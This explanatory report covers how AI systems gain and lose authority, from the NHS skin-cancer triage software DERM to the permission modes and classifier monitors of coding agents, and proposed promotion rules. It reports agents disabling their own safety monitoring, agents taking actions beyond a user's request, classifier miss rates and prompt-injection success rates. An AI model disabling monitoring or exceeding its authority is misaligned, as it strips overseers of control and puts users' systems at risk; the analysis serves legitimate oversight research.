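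Long waiting times are the main reason for letting AI discharge some patients alone. General practitioners (GPs) made more than 650,000 urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in 2023–24, and 120,000 patients did not get an answer within the 28-day standard, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so dermatologists spend much of their time on harmless lesions while people with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait.

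### From the GP to the photograph

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to pay for, describes the process in its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). After the GP's referral, a photographer or healthcare assistant takes pictures of the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens called a dermoscope, and checks whether DERM can assess it. The software is not suitable for lesions that are open, too large for the lens, hidden by hair or a tattoo, or on the palms, soles or nails. A dermatologist reviews these lesions, about a quarter of the total.

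DERM labels each remaining lesion as one of three cancers, one of three pre-cancerous or doubtful types, or benign. It chooses the most serious label that the image plausibly supports, even if another is more likely, so it labels a probable wart as melanoma (which causes most skin cancer deaths) if the lesion also crosses the melanoma threshold. If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. Otherwise, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do.

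### What the second read caught

At first, a dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every case that DERM marked for discharge, a step usually called a "second read". *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes the results at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk between July 2021 and October 2022. The company replaced version A of the software with version B partway through this period.

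| Software and site | Cases DERM marked for discharge | Discharges the second reader overturned | Cancers found among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 | 11 |
| Version A, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 | 1 |
| Version B, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 | 0 |
| Version B, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 | 0 |

The second readers overturned 39% of the discharges. Their 1,317 objections led to only 12 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 110 objections, and hospital dermatologists discharged 476 of the patients themselves. An override rate this high would normally be a strong argument against giving an AI more authority, but these second readers were cautious, and most of their objections only created extra work.

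DERM also did well on the lesions it referred. The researchers had a confirmed diagnosis for 8,571 lesions, of which 1,150 were cancers. Version A labeled 165 of 173 melanomas correctly, and version B labeled all 76 of its melanomas correctly, though with so few cases it could still miss about one in 25. Of the 248 cancers overall that version B assessed, it labeled 246 as cancer and sent the other two to a dermatologist as pre-cancerous. Depending on the hospital and version, DERM marked between 15% and 31% of all referred patients for discharge.

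Thomas and colleagues concluded that this was enough evidence to remove the second read for low-risk lesions. Some of them work for Skin Analytics. Thomas is a dermatologist at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, which later removed the second read.

### Why 99% is easy to reach

Supporters of DERM often cite its negative predictive value, the share of patients it clears who do not have cancer. Skin Analytics has advertised a value of 99.8%. When cancer is rare, even a useless test scores well on this measure. In version A's Birmingham data, 140 of 4,635 lesions were melanomas, so a program that called every lesion "not melanoma" would have been right 97.0% of the time while missing all 140. DERM scored 99.7% and missed seven of the melanomas.

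The table shows how several tests would perform on 1,000 lesions, 60 of them cancer. The last two rows use accuracy figures from Marsden and colleagues' 2023 study, which compared DERM with dermatologists who saw patients in person. Specificity is the share of harmless lesions a test clears.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients cleared | Cancers missed | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
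| Clear everyone | 0% | 100% | 1,000 | 60 | 94.0% |
| An invented weak test | 80% | 70% | 670 | 12 | 98.2% |
| DERM | 96.0% | 45.0% | 425 | 2.4 | 99.4% |
| Dermatologists in person | 93.8% | 77.4% | 731 | 3.7 | 99.5% |

DERM misses a third fewer cancers than the dermatologists, and they clear far more patients, but neither difference shows in their negative predictive values, which are almost the same. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in a consultancy's 2024 paper for NHS England, DERM was right 99.8% of the time when it ruled out melanoma and dermatologists were right 98.9% of the time, at a similar rate of disease. These percentages alone don't show which missed fewer melanomas, because that also depends on how many patients each cleared.

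### Removing the check

Chelsea and Westminster used DERM to assess more than 10,000 patients between 2022 and the end of 2024, according to Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *Trust expands use of regulated AI to safely speed up patient access* (2024). In March 2025 it began discharging patients with benign lesions without its dermatology team reviewing them, as Health Tech Digital's *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital pioneers autonomous artificial intelligence (AI) pathway* reported. *Deploying AI for skin cancer in NHS*, which seems to describe the same London service, reports that the move was based on 10,737 cases, in which DERM caught 97.3% of cancers and cleared 74.0% of benign lesions. More than 20 other hospitals were using DERM to assist doctors, according to BBC News' *AI used for skin cancer checks at London hospital*.

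The hospital trust later extended the arrangement to its other site, West Middlesex.

DERM received a British safety certificate, UKCA Class IIa, in June 2022, after an outside body examined the company's quality controls and technical documents. Skin Analytics' *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS FT pioneers autonomous AI dermatology* reports that NHS England confirmed in February 2024 that this class, or the European Class III, was enough for autonomous diagnosis. The second read in Birmingham and West Suffolk was therefore voluntary.

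DERM received its European certificate in February 2025, according to Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification*. The certificate is for Class III, the strictest category for medical devices, and covers clinical decisions made without oversight. Such a certificate concerns whether the device is safe and performs as its maker claims, but doesn't establish that it saves dermatologists' time or that staff at a particular hospital photograph the right lesions.

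### NICE's conditional yes

On May 1, 2025, NICE recommended DERM for NHS use for three years while the company collects more evidence. NICE wants to know how accurate DERM is when used in a remote dermatology service, compared with that service alone, particularly for people with black or brown skin. It also wants to know how many patients DERM can assess and how many face-to-face appointments it avoids. After the three years, NICE will decide whether to recommend routine use.

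NICE's committee had first called for more research. After formal complaints about the process, a panel ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early decisions and should have recommended use with safeguards. NICE changed its recommendation to match. The panel relied on the committee's existing findings, so the reversal depended on how much uncertainty NICE should accept during a trial period, which is a hard question at any promotion gate.

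In one study DERM caught 94.0% of cancers (95% confidence interval 84.7% to 98.1%), compared with 97.0% for dermatologists looking at photographs. The committee noted that the intervals overlapped and found no evidence that DERM was worse. But overlapping intervals do not show that two methods are equally good, and DERM's interval is compatible with it missing about 15% of cancers. The Swedish breast-screening trial handled this better by testing its result against a limit, set in advance, on how much worse it could acceptably be. Neither of the two main comparisons of DERM with dermatologists included such a test.

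NHS England added a gate for each hospital. It suggests starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but gives no number of cases or error rate. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* explains that the initial period lets staff practice taking good photographs and applying the exclusions. This makes sense because a mistake by the photographer can cause even an accurate AI to give a wrong result. Version A labeled two melanomas beneath the skin as benign, and reviewers later decided that staff should not have put those lesions through DERM.

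Thomas and colleagues had proposed a firmer standard that required DERM to meet its sensitivity targets for at least six months at two or more sites. The targets were 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, another potentially dangerous cancer, and 90% for the slower-growing basal cell carcinoma.

### What a second read is worth

NICE's outside assessors estimated that a human check could raise DERM's sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Skin Analytics calculates that dropping the check saves a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments.

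If 6% of those referrals are cancers and DERM can assess three-quarters of them, it sees about 450 cancers. A gain of three percentage points would mean finding 13 or 14 more, each costing roughly £4,400 and using 67 appointments. By the rule for breast screening, whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm a missed cancer does. A melanoma found six months late can kill, but many basal cell carcinomas grow slowly enough to be treatable later. The appointments matter too, because another patient waiting for one may have melanoma. If version B's record of no cancers among 734 overturned discharges is typical, the check finds almost no extra cancers for the same money and number of appointments.

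### Dermatologists' objections

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) challenged that record in a commentary published under the original study's title. They noted that when version B replaced version A, the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. Since new software should not change how many patients have cancer, they suspected that many version B patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, so the study had not yet counted their cancers.

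In *Response*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) agree that delayed results probably explain the fall and that more missed cancers could emerge, but they reply that the older version A data were more complete and also showed high sensitivity. This is a reasonable defense of DERM in general, but the strongest argument for removing the second read was the zero reported for version B. Hospital dermatologists had not discharged 464 of the 734 overturned patients, and some of those 464 may have been waiting for results.

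Anderson and colleagues also objected that DERM did not assess a quarter of cases and that the study gave no reasons. If staff had set aside the difficult lesions, DERM would have looked better than it was. The response lists the reasons: 786 lesions were too large, 693 were open or ulcerated, 588 had hair, tattoos or scars in the way, and 498 had network or image problems. Dermatologists reviewed these cases, so the exclusions did not put those patients at risk, but the accuracy figures apply only to lesions that DERM can assess.

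DERM also assesses only what someone photographs. A dermatologist who examines a patient in person may find a melanoma on her back that neither she nor the GP had noticed. Clinical experts told NICE's committee that this was an advantage of seeing patients, but that staff shortages made full-body examinations impractical for now. Replacing the appointment with photographs loses this advantage even if a human second reader reviews them, though that reader could also check the patient's medical history, while DERM analyzes only the close-up image.

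Thomas and colleagues had a final diagnosis for only 94 lesions in patients with the two darkest of six skin types, and one of those was a confirmed skin cancer of the main types. DERM referred it correctly, but one case is too few to estimate sensitivity. DERM cleared 44% of the benign lesions in this group. Later company data showed no missed cancers, though NICE considered the numbers too small. Skin Analytics points out that doctors are also less accurate on darker skin, and that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups more often end up on slow, non-urgent waiting lists.

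NICE and NHS England both recommend keeping the second read for people with black or brown skin. The company's software can automatically send patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician, which affects 2–4% of patients. This works only if someone records the skin type. In Birmingham, skin type was missing for 63% of lesions under version A and 35% under version B. A hospital could fix this by blocking the software from discharging anyone whose skin type is missing.

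Some experts doubted that DERM would free much time, because many patients who leave the urgent queue still need treatment for something else and join the routine queue. An evaluation from NIHR ARC KSS, a health research partnership in southeast England, modeled the pathway with and without a second read. The results varied by hospital, with higher costs and worse health effects at two sites, one of them apparently Chelsea and Westminster.

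### Monitoring when nobody sees the case

Removing the second read also removes the main way of finding DERM's mistakes. Hospitals biopsy suspicious lesions that DERM refers, so they learn about its false alarms, but they discover a missed cancer only if the patient comes back and someone connects the new diagnosis with the old photograph.

Dropping the second read can make the AI look more accurate than before. Suppose DERM assesses lesions that include 600 cancers and misses 30 of them. Second readers find 18 of the 30, so the hospital knows of 588 cancers and calculates a sensitivity of 570/588, or 97%. The hospital then drops the second read. The next year DERM again misses 30 of 600 cancers, but only six of those patients return to the same hospital in time to be counted. The calculated sensitivity rises to 570/576, or 99%, although DERM performed the same in both years.

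Thomas and colleagues found no patients who were discharged with either version and later returned to the same service with cancer. But patients from the last months of the study had little time to return, and some could have gone elsewhere. About a quarter of melanomas are found through routine referrals or follow-up appointments, outside the urgent pathway. Matching discharged patients with the national cancer registry a year or two later would find most of these cases. Hospitals could also keep a second read for a random sample of discharges and pool the results nationally, since one hospital's sample would contain very few missed cancers.

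Skin Analytics is responsible for monitoring DERM's performance. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025), individual hospitals need not monitor it unless they agree to do so with the company. The company sends its partners quarterly reports, and the body that certified DERM reviews its safety reports. NHS England promised an independent group to advise on what data to collect. Skin Analytics, which earns £30 per assessment, still produces most of the evidence about whether DERM's assessments are safe.

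By October 2026, Skin Analytics reported that DERM had assessed more than 250,000 patients and detected about 98% of skin cancers, up from 97% in its data to November 2023. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 poster by company staff, gives sensitivities from 94.6% to 98.1%, depending on the type of lesion. Better software may explain the improvement. Most of the data probably come from hospitals that still had a second read, but the figures will become harder to interpret as more hospitals drop the second read.

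In autumn 2026, NHS England's South East region began introducing DERM at all 18 of its hospital trusts, in a three-year program that adds 9 million people to the area covered. The company expects early discharges to free about 27,000 appointments a year, and it reports that DERM's negative predictive value for skin cancer is 99.5%. If each freed appointment corresponds to one discharged patient, about 135 discharged patients a year would have a cancer that DERM missed, though dermatologists would have missed some of these cancers too.

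In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced European certification for DERM Zero, a version of the product that works autonomously from an ordinary smartphone picture. The evidence NICE reviewed came from pictures taken through a dermoscope, mostly by trained staff, so it is little help in predicting how well DERM Zero would perform.

### What would bring the second read back

Skin Analytics must confirm every year that its collection of the promised evidence is on track, and NICE can revise or withdraw its recommendation if the company stops collecting it. But withdrawal would not cancel the safety certificates, and NICE's guidance does not bind hospitals. NHS England's advice describes when a hospital may drop the second read but sets no error rate at which the hospital should reinstate it.

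Thomas and colleagues come closest to proposing a demotion rule. They recommend investigating every missed cancer, keeping a register of problems with thresholds for closer review, and monitoring more intensively after software updates. They describe the second read as a safety net until performance reaches its targets. A hospital could turn this into a rule by restoring the second read after any major update, or whenever sensitivity for melanoma falls below 95%. To apply the sensitivity threshold, it would need a reliable count of the melanomas DERM missed.

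Going back to human review would be fairly easy at one hospital, because Skin Analytics sells second reads by its own dermatologists for £17 each. It would be harder across a region that had already given the freed appointments to other patients. The government's ten-year health plan also adds some pressure against going back, because the government expects AI triage to be standard in dermatology by 2028–29, subject to NICE's approval. NICE's three-year evidence period ends in May 2028.

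## Coding agents: permission prompts and what replaces them

A software developer can give a coding agent more authority by pressing two keys and take it back a minute later. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, by contrast, used DERM on more than 10,000 patients before letting it discharge anyone on its own.

A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. The commands carry most of the risk, since a single command can delete a database or send a password to a stranger. The original safeguard was the permission prompt, in which the agent shows its next action and waits for the developer to approve it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a second AI model that can answer these prompts in the developer's place.

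### Six modes and a sandbox

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes for its coding agent, Claude Code. Suppose a developer at the refund shop asks it to fix a bug in the checkout page. In plan mode, Claude Code reads the code and writes a proposal but doesn't edit the page. In manual mode, it asks her before it edits the file and again before it runs the tests. In "accept edits" mode, it edits files in the project folder without asking, but still asks before it runs the tests.

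In auto mode, the agent does both without asking, and a second model, the classifier, checks the riskier actions in her place. By default, the classifier lets the agent save the fix to the shop's code repository but blocks it from changing the live website.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Other actions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reads files and writes a plan | Edits wait until a person approves the plan | Advisory, or staging if the agent then carries out the plan |
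| Manual | Reads files | A person approves them | Staging |
| Accept edits | Reads files, and edits, moves or deletes those in the project folder | A person approves them | Delegated routing for the listed actions, staging for the rest |
| Auto | Reads files and edits those in the project folder | The classifier allows or blocks them | Delegated routing |
| Don't ask | Reads files and takes actions on a list written in advance | The software refuses them | Delegated routing without escalation |
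| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few extreme actions still need approval | Almost no authority limits |

OpenAI's agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a boundary the operating system enforces around the files and networks a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what Codex can do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask. In the standard mode, Codex edits files and runs routine commands inside the project folder, and asks a person before using the internet or going outside the folder. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers those requests. Full access removes both the sandbox and the requests. Codex also has a read-only setting for planning.

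OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") points out that switching to Auto-review changes who answers the agent's requests but not what the sandbox lets the agent reach without asking. OpenAI and Anthropic also chose different defaults. In September 2026 OpenAI still recommended starting with a human reviewer, whereas current versions of Claude Code normally start in auto mode.

### How often people say yes

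Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing too many.

The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most of the requests may have been fine, as at the refund desk. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, although many of those rejections were probably about design preferences rather than safety.

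Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

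The experiments on doctors and radiologists used too many planted errors to show what happens when errors are rare. In this test each person saw only one, often after dozens of harmless prompts, and the result was much worse. But the testers were working on other people's code, and a developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her own work. Fatigue may also not explain all of the decline, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

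Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

### Watching the work or ignoring it

People also approve fewer steps as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had reached 750. Interruptions rose too. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

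Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A less reassuring interpretation is that they grew tired of the prompts and stopped checking, and that they interrupt more for other reasons.

The stated reasons for interrupting are consistent with both. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. Claude itself classified the interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input however they supervise the agent.

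Whether interruptions rise or fall with experience can also depend on whether they are counted per turn or per action. If a new user's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains 20, interruptions fall from 1 to 0.45 per 100 actions, even as the rate per turn rises from 5% to 9%. The people who reach 750 sessions and those who gave up after 30 may also have differed from the start.

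Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of turns. Users who interrupt 60% of those turns and 8% of the others are clearly paying attention, and they interrupt about 9% of turns overall. Users who interrupt 9% of turns whether or not there is a mistake have about the same overall rate. To tell the two groups apart, Anthropic would need to know which turns contained a mistake and compare the interruption rates for turns with and without one.

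A planted-error test on real projects could supply that information, provided the software prevented any damage. It should include new and experienced users and measure whether they stop a bad action and whether they notice a bad result before they use it. The second measure is important because a developer who never reads a command but always reads the finished code would fail a test of permission prompts while still supervising the work. Following the same people over time would show whether they had changed or whether less cautious people had stayed with the product.

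Some data support the less reassuring interpretation. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts Python. Because a Python program can do nearly anything, a developer may approve almost everything while thinking she has approved one routine tool.

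### Checking the finished code

On many teams, a developer or agent also submits finished changes as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the product. This review applies staging to a whole piece of work instead of a single command. Claude Code's auto mode preserves this step by default, since the classifier blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved.

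Humans also remain involved before that point. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the code. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, the figure counts a pull request as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. Only 11.9% of pull requests met that definition, although AI completed 91.3% of code changes as of September.

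That cutoff measures how much people took part but not how well they checked the work. A pull request counts as autonomous if a developer corrected it twice, but not if she typed "continue" three times. Still, the figure shows that a person can direct most of the work while an agent writes nearly all the code.

Reviewing finished code works because code is unusually easy to check. The reviewer can run it, test it, compare it with the old version and restore that version if necessary. But reverting the code does not undo a password leak, and the leak may not appear in the code at all. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, but for those actions a review afterwards comes too late.

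Faster agents also give reviewers more to read. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. If the number of reviewers stays the same, they have less time for each one, and fatigue may shift from permission prompts to the final review.

### What the second model misses

Claude Code's classifier checks most shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project folder in two stages. A quick filter flags actions that look suspicious, and a slower step reasons about those. Claude Code can normally read files and edit those inside the folder without this check, because neither can do much lasting harm. In the version Anthropic describes, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive excuse cannot affect the result.

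Anthropic published the error rates of that version at each stage.

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request, missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside, missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower step removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. This trade is deliberate, since people who face constant false alarms may turn the system off. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

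Suppose the classifier reviews 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. It blocks about 40 harmless actions and about eight of the dangerous ones. Five in six of its blocks are mistaken, but each usually delays the agent only briefly while it tries another way. The chance that it stops all ten dangerous actions is 0.83¹⁰, or 16%. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a week with the same share of dangerous ones, about 17 dangerous actions would go through every week.

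The testers in Anthropic's experiment would have let through eight or nine of the ten. But a developer who carefully reads every command might let none through, and Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a person. It advises people to keep personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

The calculation treats errors as independent, which they probably are not. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly labeled the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, asking the agent to "clean up" a pull request does not authorize it to overwrite the project's shared history. Developers who habitually give vague instructions could therefore encounter this error much more often than those who give precise ones.

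*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three, so developers faced three prompts instead of 720.

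In tests with artificial cases, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions that went too far. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because each company wrote its own test. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review cannot guarantee security and is not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so their result reflects the models more than the classifier. Auto-review made a larger difference for Codex, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access. OpenAI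 released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may do so because they work on more delicate systems.

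The agent can also ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and calls such stops an important kind of oversight. But auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so a developer who switches to it to avoid permission prompts also loses some useful questions about what she meant.

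### Promotion by keystroke

The user usually decides how much authority a coding agent has, one session at a time, whereas hospitals, insurers and state officials decided this for the earlier systems. Pressing Shift+Tab switches Claude Code to the next mode. Some permission prompts include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and the plan approval screen has a similar one, so a developer can accept a plan and give the agent more autonomy at once.

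She does not have to show how well the agent has performed or get anybody else's agreement. That may be reasonable for an experiment on her own computer, where she bears the loss. It is harder to defend when the computer has access to her employer's customer records, because she is accepting a risk for people who have no say.

Convenience can drive these choices as much as trust. Codex used to have a shortcut that let it work inside the project folder without approval prompts. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that many people put the shortcut in their scripts because it was the easiest way to keep the agent running, even though OpenAI never officially documented it. OpenAI has since removed the shortcut.

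The supplier can also promote the agent for thousands of users at once by changing the default. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and later extended this to other customers. People who had set a different default could keep it. The change was closer to a promotion gate than a user's keystroke is, because Anthropic published its evidence. But the company compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, which is an easier standard to meet than a careful reviewer.

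Demotion is automatic but can be very brief. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. If an agent is running unattended and there is nobody to ask, the software refuses the action and the agent continues with the rest of the task.

Employers can restrict how much permission users give a coding agent. Administrators can turn off Claude Code's auto mode or set the starting mode for sessions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company confines Codex to the read-only and project-folder sandboxes, which rules out full access. These controls limit the agent's authority but, unlike an organization's promotion rules, don't specify what evidence would justify raising the limit.

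### Limits the agent cannot change

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Limits on an agent's authority therefore have to be explicit, and something outside the agent has to enforce them.

The program surrounding the model enforces Claude Code's permission rules, and Anthropic notes that a user's instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. If a developer types "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block the agent from uploading its changes. But in a long session the software may shorten the conversation and drop that message. A written rule that denies the command stays in force in every mode, including bypass.

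The classifier is also outside the agent, but it has to infer what the user meant, so it will sometimes be wrong. A sandbox doesn't depend on that inference. If the refund shop never wants the agent to change its payment records, it is safest to run the agent where it has no password for them.

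## Proposed rules for promoting and demoting AI systems

A developer can switch a coding agent to auto mode without any evidence that it is ready. Several designs published in 2026, most of them untested, would require such evidence, and some would also reduce a system's authority automatically when its results get worse. Interest in these designs has grown because people struggle to approve every action an agent takes, a problem that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes.

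### Which decisions qualify

An organization first has to choose which decisions it would ever hand over to AI. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from a management research center, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer, and risk is high when a mistake is costly or hard to reverse. The briefing's examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

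| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Recommended approach | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, while a person watches for patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Automate within strict limits, while people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Let the AI propose and people choose | Writing campaign ideas |
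| Strategic | High | High | Let people decide with the AI's analysis | Balancing power use against service quality |

Routine decisions suit delegated routing, and strategic ones belong in the advisory stage. Consequential decisions are the hardest to assign to a stage. One NZ's leaders set a rule that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and they use it to decide which customer requests need a person. They also test each new agent on a small group of customers first.

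A decision can change type while the software stays the same. One NZ's marketing teams began by asking agents for ideas and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR treats as a move from exploratory to strategic. The matrix is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews show how managers sort decisions but don't test whether sorting them this way prevents mistakes. The matrix doesn't specify how good an AI must be before a company automates a routine decision.

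### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* proposes a numerical test for promotion. The system learns a professional's way of working and holds autonomy separately for each skill. At first it only observes. It then writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. Next comes staging, and finally the system performs the skill alone while a person steps in for exceptions. The move from observing to drafting needs only a person's authorization after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion must meet all of these conditions:

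ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋ₖ)

ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ_corr

share of outputs in *W*ₜ with *Q*(*x*) ≥ τ is at least *p*

H_auth = 1

- *W*ₜ is the latest window, a run of *N* consecutive outputs for one skill. Windows do not overlap.
- ρ(*W*) is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that needed a human correction.
- *k* is how many windows back the comparison goes. The design uses 3.
- τ_corr is the highest correction rate allowed.
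- *Q*(*x*) is an automatic quality score for output *x*, τ is the lowest acceptable score, and *p* is the share of outputs that must reach it. This condition applies only if a validated scorer exists.
- H_auth is 1 if a person has recorded an authorization and 0 otherwise.

Of these limits, the design sets only *k* = 3, so the other numbers here are invented. The refund shop uses windows of 100 small damage claims and sets τ_corr at 5%, τ at 0.8 and *p* at 90%. In four successive windows, clerks correct 12, 9, 6 and 4 of the AI's proposals. The latest rate of 4% is below both the 12% of three windows earlier and the 5% limit. The scorer gives 93 of the latest 100 proposals at least 0.8. The software therefore qualifies to pay these claims alone, but it can start only after the finance manager signs.

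The first condition is a poor test of readiness, so the rule relies mainly on the 5% limit. A skill that needed no corrections in any window could never pass the first condition, because its rate could not fall below zero. A skill whose true correction rate stayed at 4% would pass it about 43% of the time, because the counts in two windows of 100 vary by chance.

A skill loses autonomy, with no signature needed, as soon as its correction rate exceeds another limit, ρ_demote, or the system's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs exceeds u_max. If the shop set ρ_demote at 8%, nine corrections in 100 claims would trigger demotion. To regain its autonomy, the skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorization.

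This rule is weakest for a skill that already runs alone. Most of its errors go uncounted, as with DERM after a hospital drops the second read, so ρ falls even if the AI gets no better. If the automatic scorer is reliable, it can still flag a decline. Otherwise the shop has to keep reviewing a random sample and calculate ρ from that.

A quality score can fall because the AI has got worse, the professional has changed methods, or the scoring criteria have changed. *The Digital Apprentice* reserves rollback and more frequent review for the first case.

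The only trial used 40 to 60 prompts in each test, with one language model writing answers and another grading them. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the designers turned a professional's materials into explicit guidance. It fell to 0.930 when the topic changed and recovered when the system switched methods. The trial shows that the system can detect and repair a drop in graded quality, but it did not test whether the promotion formula picks skills that are ready.

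### The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, specifies what software should record when people and agents share work. An agent starts in shadow mode. In trial mode, its output can reach the customer, but a person reviews every result. The definition of trial mode does not specify whether the review comes before or after delivery, which distinguishes staging from delegated routing. In production mode, the organization's policy determines which results a person reviews.

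Besides agreement, override and incident rates, the protocol recommends recording policy violations, speed, cost and how often the agent declines to decide. The organization should also check whether results hold across teams, shifts and kinds of data.

Each override includes the exact change and the reviewer's reason. An optional flag marks whether the reviewer kept the agent's decision and only improved its wording. The flag is "true" if a refund clerk softens the apology in a letter, and "false" if she sends a new kettle instead of money. Both changes count toward the override rate, but only the second suggests that the agent judged the case badly.

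An example policy for choosing how closely to review each result applies these rules in order:

| Condition | Review |
|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record only |
| Trial mode | Full review |
| Production, high or critical importance | Full review |
| Production, confidence below 0.70 | Full review |
| Production, confidence from 0.70 to below 0.85 | Spot check |
| Production, confidence of 0.85 or more | None, or a random sample |

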